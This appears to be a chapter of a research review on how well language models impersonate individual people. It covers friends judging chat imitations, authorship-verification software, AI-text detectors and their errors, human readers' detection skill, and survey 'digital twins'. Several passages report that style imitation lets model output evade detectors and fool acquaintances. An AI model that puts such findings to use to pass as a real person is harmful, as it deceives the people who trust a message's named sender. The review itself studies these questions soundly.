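The gap between 44% for the best fine-tuned program and 25% for the best prompted one is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. But it may not show that closer imitation deceives more people, because the judges could choose only between the friend and an AI, and a program could fail simply by sounding like a chatbot.

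According to Shi and colleagues, the prompted models were often too polished and too enthusiastic, however many personal details they worked in. One judge rejected Claude for having "way too much enthusiasm", although it had picked up the abbreviations and slang. GPT-4o had access to the same kind of memories but passed in only one chat in twenty, so knowing facts about the friend did not make up for the wrong manner.

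Training on almost anybody's text messages might remove that manner from a model. Shi and colleagues could have settled this by training a model on a stranger's messages and having it pose as the friend, but they did not run this comparison. If that model also passed in 40% of chats, it would mean the programs had learned to text like a person in general, whereas a pass rate of 25% would mean they had learned to text like the friend. The results for different amounts of training data are ambiguous in the same way, because a model trained on 13,000 examples instead of 500 gets more practice at both.

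The memories, though, were specific to each person, and adding them to the fully trained model raised its success only from 42% to 44%, which could easily be chance. The average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7 on personal topics but fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on general topics. The program sometimes inserted a remembered detail where it didn't belong.

Two of the published chats also suggest that judges overlooked contradictory or doubtful statements when the texting sounded right. In one, the program called the number of classes it had skipped "insane", then said it hadn't skipped any, only homework. The judge was certain it was the friend. In the other, a program without memory claimed to have once owned an expensive camera and taken pictures of friends. The judge couldn't remember the friend being into photography, but still gave the chat a 6.

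So the gap shows that quality matters, at least up to a point, to people who know the target, since they were rarely fooled by a recognisable chatbot, but it doesn't show that a program gets more convincing the more it resembles one particular friend. To test that, it helps to keep the imitation the same and change the judges.

### The same replies, judged by friends and by strangers

In March 2026, Guo and colleagues tested imitations of the volunteer whose ten years of private messages they had used to compare fine-tuning and retrieval. The volunteer answered 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Five programs built on the same small model answered them too. One used only fine-tuning, one only retrieval, and one only a memory system. The other two combined fine-tuning with retrieval or with memory. Judges then ranked the six replies to each question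 by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Random guessing would have put the real reply first one time in six.

Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was a close relative. The other five were strangers who read a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and background. The strangers ranked machine replies first at least as often as the real ones, and clearly preferred the replies of the program that had only the memory system to the volunteer's. The friends ranked the real replies first most often, and ranked that program among the worst.

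One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower life of small ones. The volunteer replied, "Big cities. You get to meet all kinds of people", and added that you see more there. The memory program's reply also leaned towards big cities, but mentioned sometimes wanting to slow down and enjoy the quiet. The reply from the program that combined memory with fine-tuning described small cities as "too slow for me". Of the five machine replies, this blunt one got the best average rank and the memory program's more balanced one got the worst. Both replies roughly matched the volunteer's opinion, so they differed mostly in how firmly they stated it.

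This result partly makes up for the comparison missing from *IMPersona*. The strangers preferred the memory program to the real volunteer, much as the *Question Time* participants preferred composed answers to live speech. If the program's only fault had been that it sounded like a machine, the strangers should have marked it down, as the friends did. The friends probably noticed that it didn't sound like the volunteer. Resemblance to a particular person therefore seems to matter, but only to judges who know how that person sounds.

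Judging by the friends' rankings, fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, while retrieval or memory helped more with opinions. Combinations of these methods did best overall. Friends ranked retrieval with fine-tuning above retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and above fine-tuning alone in 61%. But these rankings measure what friends found plausible. A program could do well on the opinion questions by giving the answers friends expected, even if the volunteer had changed their mind or never shared their opinion with them.

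The study had one volunteer and twelve judges, so the individual tastes of a few people could affect all of these results. The significance tests treat every comparison as independent, although many came from the same judge. A volunteer with a less distinctive writing style might have been easier to imitate convincingly, even to friends.

### An impostor in the group chat

The Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues described in November 2026, adds a human rival. Three people who know each other join one text chat. The target behaves normally and the impersonator pretends to be the target. All three discuss a problem, such as how to get a frightened baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator has up to ten minutes to decide which is which. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would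 end the game at once but are also one of the best ways for a friend to spot an impersonator.

The researchers first had ten groups of three students play without any machine. Each student played each role once, and the interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), when guessing would have given 15. Interrogators who were wrong were still 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who were right.

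The interrogator was wrong every time in the group whose members felt closest to one another, but always right in the two next closest groups. Three groups are too few to prove anything, but closeness could plausibly push the results either way, because a close friend is better both at recognising someone and at imitating them.

In interviews, the students described clues from writing style, personality and biographical facts. Most groups relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emoji, and signs of how diligent or outgoing someone was. They rarely mentioned the person's values or preferences. People have little chance to show these in a discussion about an elephant, so the game mainly tests how well a model imitates someone's writing style and personality. Researchers usually test digital twins by comparing survey answers instead.

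The team then built a program to imitate the paper's lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompting and retrieval but no fine-tuning. Whenever someone wrote in the chat, software searched an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received between 2013 and 2024 and added the 50 most relevant excerpts to the prompt. The prompt also included his results on a 120-question personality test, his description of how he texts, and a 2,400-word autobiography he had written in an hour. The program took about 25 seconds to answer, close to the typical human delay.

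The written descriptions filled gaps in the archive. The author uses the Indonesian slang "ok2", which the model treated as a typing error until he explained it in his style description. The choice of messages also mattered in early versions. A version based only on his WhatsApp chats with family wrote polite, reserved messages, while one based only on his Tinder messages wrote aggressively flirtatious ones. Both imitated his real writing, but neither would have suited a conversation with his friends.

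Few people have an archive as large as his, but such archives are becoming easier to use. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages.

### Seven rounds out of ten

Twenty of the author's friends, all men who had known him for two to thirteen years, played in pairs without knowing that a program would take part. In the first round, the program and one friend each tried to imitate the author, and the other friend judged. Seven of the 10 judges chose the program. In the third round, each friend judged the program against the author, and 13 of the 20 chose the author.

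The first result doesn't establish that the program was better at imitating the author than his own friends were. If the judges had only guessed, the program would still have won at least seven of the ten rounds about 17% of the time (in 176 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes).

$$P(\text{7 or more of 10})=\frac{120+45+10+1}{1024}=\frac{176}{1024}\approx 0.17$$

Seven or more for the human friends would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided probability is twice the one-sided value, or 0.34. Guessing would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in three, so 7 out of 10 cannot be distinguished from chance.

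The result also doesn't show that the program had no advantage. To show an advantage at the usual 5% significance level, the program would have had to win at least nine of the ten rounds, and a program with a true win rate of 70% would do that only 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that win rate, the researchers would have needed about 49 first rounds, each with friends who had not yet met the program, and the program would have had to win at least 32 of those rounds.

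The friends chose the author 13 times out of 20, which is no stronger as evidence, with a two-sided p-value of 0.26. The 95% interval for how often friends would choose him runs from 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing or recognising him four times in five. The conditions were also uneven. The author was answering two chats at once, while a separate copy of the program handled each. The friends had already read the program's messages in the first round, and half of them had spent that round imitating the author.

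Even if a larger study confirmed both rates, the imitation could still be rather rough. The program only had to beat a friend who was improvising, and it could draw on a decade of messages. Its most noticeable fault was exaggeration. Friends complained of too many emoji and of "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. One noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" early in the chat, whereas the author tends to save it for the end. Another called his partner incompetent and got no reaction, although the author "would've pushed back". The model's instructions to stay on topic may partly explain the lack of reaction.

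Exaggerating the author's style did not always make the imitation less convincing. Of the seven friends who chose the program over the author, five said they had relied on writing style. A caricature repeats the habits by which people recognise someone, so a judge looking for those habits may find more of them in the caricature than in the original. Shared history was harder to imitate. One friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The program was given the same exchange but did not refer to New Orleans.

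The game also separates passing as the author from passing as a human, a distinction the judges in *IMPersona* could not make. When asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. Since 13 had chosen the author over the program, at least seven of them had rejected the program as the author without suspecting a machine. They had been told that they were playing with the other friend, and presumably attributed the program's excessive emoji to him. The true number who noticed a machine may be lower than six, because the question suggested the idea, and the researchers had no figure for how often people suspect an AI when all the players are human.

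## Whether software and practised readers can tell from the text alone

The friends who judged imitations of people they knew could draw on years of acquaintance. An investigator or editor who doubts who wrote a letter often has only the text, and perhaps some of the supposed author's earlier writing. They may want to know whether that person wrote it or whether a machine did, and there is different software for each question. If Maria Keller wrote a letter against the bypass and then asked ChatGPT to tidy the prose, the opinions are hers, but software may still attribute the text to a machine.

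### Measuring how far apart two texts are

Authorship verification software judges from wording whether two texts have the same author. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used a neural network called LUAR, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts so that arrows for texts by the same person would point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts $a$ and $b$ depends only on the angle between their arrows:

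$$d(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The distance between two arrows is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The researchers measured it on reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 Amazon customers. Two reviews by the same customer were 0.197 apart on average, or about 37 degrees. Two reviews by different customers were 0.371 apart, or about 51 degrees. A threshold of 0.265 separated same-author from different-author pairs best, but the two groups overlap. If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, the reported averages and spread imply that the threshold misjudges about 11% of the pairs in each group.

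Gupta and Ishihara chose to imitate the 100 customers with the most consistent writing, for whom any two reviews by the same customer fell within the threshold. In December 2025 and January 2026, six models each received three reviews by one customer, totalling about 2,100 words, and wrote a new review of a product from another category, so that a shared subject would not produce a match. One prompt contained little more than an instruction to learn the style. The other listed features to imitate, such as sentence rhythm and level of detail, and included an instruction not to copy sentences or phrases. An imitation passed if it came within 0.265 of the customer's own reviews.

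| Model | Passed, short prompt | Passed, detailed prompt | Sentences copied exactly, short prompt | Sentences copied exactly, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |

If the 11% estimate is about right, a review by another customer chosen at random would pass about one time in nine, even though that customer wasn't trying to imitate anyone. Five of the six models passed less often than that.

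Gemini did much better, mostly by copying. It reused whole sentences, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me", and adapted others, turning a complaint about convincing Fitbit to add a feature into one about convincing "the developers". The ban on copying made almost no difference. Some repetition is normal, since the customers repeated 58 sentences from one half of their reviews word for word in the other half. The other models mostly repeated less than that and missed the customers' pet phrases, while Gemini used far too many. An impostor may not care whether a convincing review is original, but anyone who has the customer's real reviews can find the copied sentences with an ordinary text search.

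Customers who wrote consistently were easier to imitate. The rank correlation between how scattered a customer's own reviews were and how far the imitation was from them was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude, and weaker for the other models. Customers with unusual styles were not reliably harder to imitate. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because the researchers measured both quantities with the same vectors, and a text is on average further from a scattered set of points than from a tight set with the same centre. Still, if consistent writers are easier to imitate, the study probably overstates how often these models would pass as an ordinary customer, because it tested only the most consistent customers.

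Newer models have since replaced all six, and the prompts were ones an amateur might write. Deliberate attacks on verification software have done considerably better.

### When the subject produces the match

Some kinds of writing seem to give the opposite result. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, had six models imitate 400 ordinary writers of news articles, work emails, forum posts and blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then had to recreate the text. Verification software compared each imitation with the original and accepted 95% to 97% of the news articles and about 96% of the emails as the writer's own, but only 50% to 66% of the forum posts and about 20% of the blog posts.

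Four of the models also did the task from the summary alone. The software still accepted 93% to 94% of their news articles and about 85% of their emails. Without samples, the models had none of the journalist's prose to imitate, so the software was probably responding to the subject, since both articles reported the same events. Providing samples raised the acceptance rate by only two to four percentage points for news, but by about eleven for email, where the models may have picked up some of the writer's style.

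Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, removed most of this help. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite someone else's text in the style of each target, a writer of emails, text messages or tweets. The emails came from Enron, like those Wang and colleagues used. For three of their six verification methods, Zeng and Nini also replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with grammatical labels, which left the software only small words, punctuation and sentence patterns to compare.

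Each method produced a likelihood ratio comparing the target with some other author as the writer of the text. The great majority of the ratios favoured the other author. Ratios from one method, AdHominem, were often close to neutral, and the methods' results taken together were least conclusive for emails. Elaborate prompts, including one in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them, worked no better than a one-sentence instruction.

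LUAR and another neural method, STAR, rejected the machine's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejection was 69% higher for the imitations. Zeng and Nini attribute this to GPT-4o varying its vocabulary too much. People reuse favourite words and constructions, but the imitations contained more different words and fewer repeated patterns than the targets' own writing. This fits the Amazon results, where most of the models also repeated too little. Software built to recognise individuals may therefore reject a machine's text partly because it doesn't resemble any one person's writing.

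Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, set an easier task. Abbas gave software 500 words by a writer and two continuations, one by the same writer and one by a model, and the software had to pick the writer's. When GPT-4o had written the rival text, a method that compared style vectors was right 82% of the time, and GPT-4o itself, acting as judge, was right 68% of the time. On podcast transcripts, the vectors were right every time and GPT-4o only 33% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o apparently chose tidy prose over real speech, much as the participants in the *Question Time* study did. On fiction, GPT-4o did better, with 96% against 70% for the style vectors.

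### How detectors learn

AI-text detectors need no sample of the supposed author's writing. They estimate from the wording alone whether a machine produced a text, without the secret key that a test for a watermark requires. The older ones measure predictability. A language model goes through the text and records the probability $p_i$ that it would have given to each of the $n$ tokens, and a single number, the perplexity, summarises the result:

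$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A text's perplexity is 2 if a language model gave every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave every token one tenth. Language models tend to generate likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures how much the predictability varies through the text. Some newer methods compare the probabilities that different language models give to the same words.

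Other detectors use a neural network trained on large numbers of texts labelled as human or machine. Their developers adjust the network until its scores separate the two. The developers of Pangram, another commercial product, also collect human texts that the network wrongly flags and train it further on them. Because developers don't specify which features matter, the network can learn any difference between the two sets of examples, including differences in polish or formality that have nothing to do with whether a person or a machine wrote them.

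Whatever the method, someone has to choose the score above which a text counts as machine-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, stress that choosing this threshold means deciding which mistakes to tolerate. A lower threshold catches more machine texts but also mislabels more human ones.

### How often the best detectors are wrong

Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and novels, and on matching passages by four models from 2025. Depending on the type of text, Pangram wrongly flagged 0% to 0.8% of the human passages as machine-written, and GPTZero 0% to 2.4%. Pangram missed at most 2% of the machine passages from any model in any genre, and GPTZero at most 7%. An older free detector based on RoBERTa flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages. These figures somewhat overstate the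 accuracy of all the detectors, because the researchers set each threshold to give the best result on the same passages they used for the test.

In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on new texts from recent models. But a detector that wrongly flags up to about 1.5% of human texts could still make no errors on a sample of 200.

The research group Epoch AI ran the most relevant test for impersonation, using the June 2026 versions of the detectors. It collected 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 published bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each read five passages by each author and wrote a new one in the same style. For comparison, the models also wrote on the same topics from a plain request of a few words.

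| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Machine passages missed, plain request | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Machine passages missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Imitating a particular person therefore also helps conceal that a machine wrote the text. Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect with an earlier version of GPTZero. The detector classified 2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails as human when the model worked from a summary alone, and 54% when it had also seen five writing samples. The effect was weaker for GPT-4o, whose imitations GPTZero almost always detected outside email. Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector was better tuned to OpenAI's models.

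The chance that a flagged text is machine-written also depends on how common machine texts are, as it does when a reader makes the judgement. Suppose a detector catches 90% of imitations and wrongly flags 0.5% of human texts. If one text in ten is an imitation, 95% of the flagged texts will be machine-written. If one in a hundred is, the figure drops to 65%, and about a third of the flagged texts will have been written by people.

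An honest writer is more likely to be falsely flagged when several of their texts are tested. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked both detectors on real application essays from before ChatGPT. False positives were very rare when only the label "AI" counted, and more common when "mixed" counted too. They were more common again per applicant, because each applicant submits several essays. If the error rate is 0.5% per essay, for example, someone who submits five has about a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag.

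Outside such tests the detectors agree less. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated and GPTZero labelled human. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was wrong, but at least one must have been much less accurate on newspapers than on most of the benchmarks.

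Mixed authorship probably explains some of the disagreement. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a language model had lightly edited the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The flags were arguably correct, because a machine chose some of the words. But the findings were still the scientists' own, so it would be a mistake to conclude from a flag that a machine had made up the content.

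### Wrongly accused writers

Early detectors were unfair to non-native English writers. In 2023, researchers ran seven of them on essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but almost no essays by American eighth-graders. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

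The likely cause was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which are easier to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT replace the students' words with ones a native speaker might choose, the detectors flagged far fewer essays as machine-written.

Detection has improved a lot since then, though not with every detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. Four simple detectors based on token probabilities flagged nearly all of them as machine-written, and the RoBERTa detector flagged 93%. Four newer detectors, which use model probabilities in more elaborate ways, flagged fewer than 1%, and one of these, Binoculars, flagged almost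 none.

Park and colleagues also had versions of the same manuscripts edited professionally by native speakers. One detector's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8% after editing, while another's rose from 25% to 32%. Since the author and the content stayed the same, the scores must partly reflect style.

The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it measures how often detectors wrongly flag non-native writers' work, but not whether they do so more often than with native speakers' work. It also did not test Pangram or GPTZero. Their low error rates in other tests are encouraging, but don't establish that the old bias is gone for every kind of second-language writing. A low false-positive rate can also mean that a detector seldom flags anything. In a 2025 test on magazine and newspaper articles, described below, the strictest setting of Binoculars flagged no human articles,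 but caught only 40% of the machine-written ones.

### Readers with and without practice

In early experiments, people without software did little better than guessing. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 participants to judge whether a person or a language model had written profiles of the kind used for job applications, dating sites and holiday rentals. In the three main experiments they were right 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Paying them for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether it was right.

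Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, so they were not guessing at random. They shared mistaken ideas about how machines write. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human, although both were about as common in machine-written profiles as in human ones. They also tended to take grammatical errors and long words as signs of a machine, although both were more typical of people. A crude rule based on whether other readers had found a profile nonsensical or repetitive was right 59% of the time, so the profiles contained usable evidence.

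The researchers then used software to pick out machine-written profiles with features that people associate with humans. Readers judged 66% of these to be human, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had written. The selected profiles did better because they matched readers' expectations, not because the machine had become better at writing like a person in general. Matching expectations is also the best explanation for the *Question Time* ratings.

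Language models have improved greatly since then, but some readers have learned to recognise their prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed readers articles from magazines and newspapers alongside articles that a model had written under the same headlines. Four readers who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, labelled 57% of the model's articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written. They were no better at telling the two apart than the participants of a few years earlier, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

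Five other readers, who regularly used language models for writing or editing, caught 93% of the machine-written articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. They had no special training and received no feedback. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles across five batches. Of the detectors tested, only Pangram came close, while GPTZero caught 85% of the machine-written articles overall. The majority vote was still right on every article in the last batch, where OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the machine articles and was told to avoid the signs the readers had reported using.

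Inexperienced readers suspected any elaborate word, while practised readers knew which words models overused at the time, such as "crucial" and "testament". Practised readers also noticed when everyone quoted in an article spoke the same way, or when its experts were repeatedly named Emily or Sarah. Human journalists were more likely to repeat "says", where the model used synonyms.

The five readers achieved their near-perfect score as a group, because they looked for different things. One of them caught at least 87% of the machine's articles in the first three batches, but only 17% when o1-pro wrote them, and none in the last batch. This reader had learned to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human, and o1-pro used plenty of both. Jakesch and colleagues had found this among the mistaken ideas of untrained readers. What a reader learns from one model can be misleading with the next,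 and these five have not been tested on the models of late 2026.

Five readers is also a very small sample, and Russell and colleagues chose them because they were likely to do well. After one reader did almost perfectly in a pilot, they recruited four more with a similar background. The results show how well some people can judge whether a machine wrote a whole article when that is their task. They provide little evidence about how the same people would react to two sentences in a news feed, and none about recognising an individual's writing, since the readers never had to decide *which* human had written anything.

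### Failing both tests and still convincing the reader

Readers may believe an imitation even if verification software rejects it and a detector flags it as machine text. Gupta and Ishihara expect this to be common, since lay readers seldom examine style closely. Their study did not test this, and neither did those of Wang and colleagues or Zeng and Nini, because none of them had human judges. The *Question Time* experiment supports the idea, because participants found the machine's answers more authentic even though a detector could usually identify them.

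Software that compares a letter with Keller's other writing needs several hundred words known to be hers, which a typical newspaper reader doesn't have. A detector needs no such sample, but someone has to think of using it and have enough text to test. Jabarian and Imas found GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for passages under 50 words, which would include many social media posts, though Pangram still mostly worked.

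It also wouldn't be sensible for most people to check every message. Suppose that one in a thousand messages from your friends' accounts is an imitation, and that you run each message through verification software that errs 11% of the time on both real and fake messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it would wrongly reject about 110 real ones and have an 89% chance of catching the fake. You would soon stop paying attention to the alarms. If you simply trusted the name on each message, you would be right 999 times in 1,000, though an impostor benefits from that trust.

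People who have plenty of someone's genuine writing may never compare new messages with it. Zeng and Nini recall the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later saw that he put them in different grammatical positions than she did. Her family and friends presumably had years of her real emails but had no reason to study the punctuation.

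## Machine answers in opinion surveys

Debbie Starbuck's family could have compared the emails they received with older ones, but a survey answer is often just a ticked box, with no writing style to examine. The public usually sees only the percentages. Researchers and companies now ask language models to answer surveys in place of people because it is cheaper, and programs that use these models also pose as people in ordinary online surveys. In both cases, someone may believe that real people hold opinions that only a machine has stated.

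### Imitating a population

Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2022). For each person in an American survey, they wrote a short first-person life story from details such as age, race and party, and had GPT-3 continue it with an answer. They then compared the model's answers with those of the matching groups of real people, such as Republican women.

The life stories also correct for whose writing the model learned from. If $b$ is a type of life story, the estimated share of the population giving answer $a$ is

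$$P(a)=\sum_b P(b)\,P(a\mid b),$$

where $P(b)$ is the share of such people in the real population and $P(a\mid b)$ is the model's probability of the answer given that life story. Suppose drivers wrote 90% of the online text about Maria Keller's bypass but make up only half of the town. If the model gives drivers a 70% chance of supporting the bypass and everyone else 30%, weighting by text gives 66% support and weighting by population gives 50%. But the 70% and the 30% come from the model, and the weighting can't correct them if they are wrong.

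GPT-3 reproduced many of the patterns in the American surveys, but later results have been uneven. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed evidence. It also cites a test on the European Social Survey, in which telling the model each respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight found that models missed the real figures for voting intention and President Trump's approval by 4 to 23 percentage points. According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the errors for demographic groups averaged about 8 points, and even the best model almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did.

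Results with newer models are still mixed. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a quick and a slow way of drawing samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human samples. But Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports that researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University found that one commercial simulation's results closely matched those of 7,755 British participants from seven online sampling services.

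*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared a specially trained model with the simple assumption that every group answers as its country does overall. The average error, measured by total variation, was 0.045 for the model and 0.056 for the assumption, which means that about 4.5% of a group's simulated answers would have to change to match the real ones, against 5.6% under the assumption. The model did better at predicting which groups were above or below average, and was right about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

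### Too little disagreement within groups

Members of simulated samples often agree with each other too much. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows one way this happens. When a model was asked how answers were distributed between two options, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When it was asked 200 separate times for one answer drawn from that distribution, it chose the first option every time.

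The same behaviour can produce stereotypes. Suppose 60% of a town's conservatives and 40% of its liberals oppose the bypass. A model that always gives the more likely answer will have every conservative oppose it and every liberal support it, which widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 100. If the two groups are the same size, overall opposition is still 50%, so anyone who checked only the overall figure would find nothing wrong.

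Actual simulations are usually less extreme. The 2026 revision of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured these faults in Claude Opus 5.5's simulations of 1,052 American adults. Given only each person's demographic profile, the model produced answers that varied 70% as much as the real ones. The average correlation between a person's ideology and their other attitudes was 0.57 in the simulation and 0.26 among the real people, so the simulated conservatives and liberals were much more predictable than actual ones. The simulation also exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 8.2, so a researcher who used it to plan an experiment would recruit far too few people.

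### Twins from two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues wanted to know whether more information about each person would help. An AI interviewer talked with each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours, asking about their life stories and views on society. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the model's prompt and told it to answer as that person. They tested these digital twins on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, after removing questions that largely duplicated the interview.

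People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time, while the twins matched it 69.4% of the time. The usual score divides the second figure by the first:

$$\frac{\text{twin's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with their own earlier answers}}=\frac{69.4}{79.5}\approx 0.87$$

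The 2024 version of the paper reported the better-known figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is also a ratio, so it does not mean that the twins answered correctly 85% of the time. How impressive the figure is depends on what a method with no knowledge of the individual would score.

| Source of the answer | Agreement with the person | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
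|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin, demographic profile only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin, interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin, interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75, so the last column shows how much of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency each twin closed. The twin based on the interview closed half of it, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than it appears from the figure of 0.87. The twin based on the demographic profile closed almost none of it.

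Scores can also exceed 1.00. If someone gives their settled answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, then when asked twice they will give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always gives the settled answer will agree with them 90% of the time and score 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

The interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model something to infer it from in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The twins depended little on how people talked, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7% when Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries. A model can evidently imitate a person's opinions more accurately without any sample of their style, whereas the fine-tuned programs in *IMPersona* succeeded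 mostly through style.

Twins based on both interviews and survey answers also showed less flattening and stereotyping, although neither disappeared. Their answers varied 87% as much as the real ones, and the average correlation with ideology fell to 0.38. But none of the twins predicted what participants did with real money in economic games any better than the sample average.

### A correlation of 0.20

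Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. After registering how they would measure the twins' performance, they ran 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

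The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.197 across outcomes. If both sets of answers follow bell curves, this means that when two people differ, their twins differ in the same direction about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Peng and colleagues also measured how close each twin's answer was to the person's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Hundreds of extra answers from each person thus made the model slightly better at ranking people, but brought its answers hardly any closer to theirs.

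This result need not contradict that of Park and colleagues, because the two scores measure different things. An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Three people rate three statements from 0 (disagree) to 10 (agree), and each person's twin gives the group's average.

| | Nurses deserve higher pay | The town needs a bypass | Pubs should allow smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 4 | 1 |
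| Ben | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Carla | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Every twin | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Along each row, a twin's answers to the three statements have a correlation of 0.99 with its person's, because everyone likes nurses more than smoke. The group averages are also exactly right. Within a column, though, the twins' answers don't show whether Ann or Ben is keener on the bypass. Park and colleagues' score measures agreement across a whole questionnaire, so it gives credit for predicting what most people think. Someone who wants to imitate Ann needs to predict how she differs from other people, and Peng and colleagues' correlation gives credit only for that.

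Wellyanto and colleagues conclude that a model can match a population without matching the individuals in it. The example shows that this is possible, but Peng and colleagues' twins often failed to match the population too. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes.

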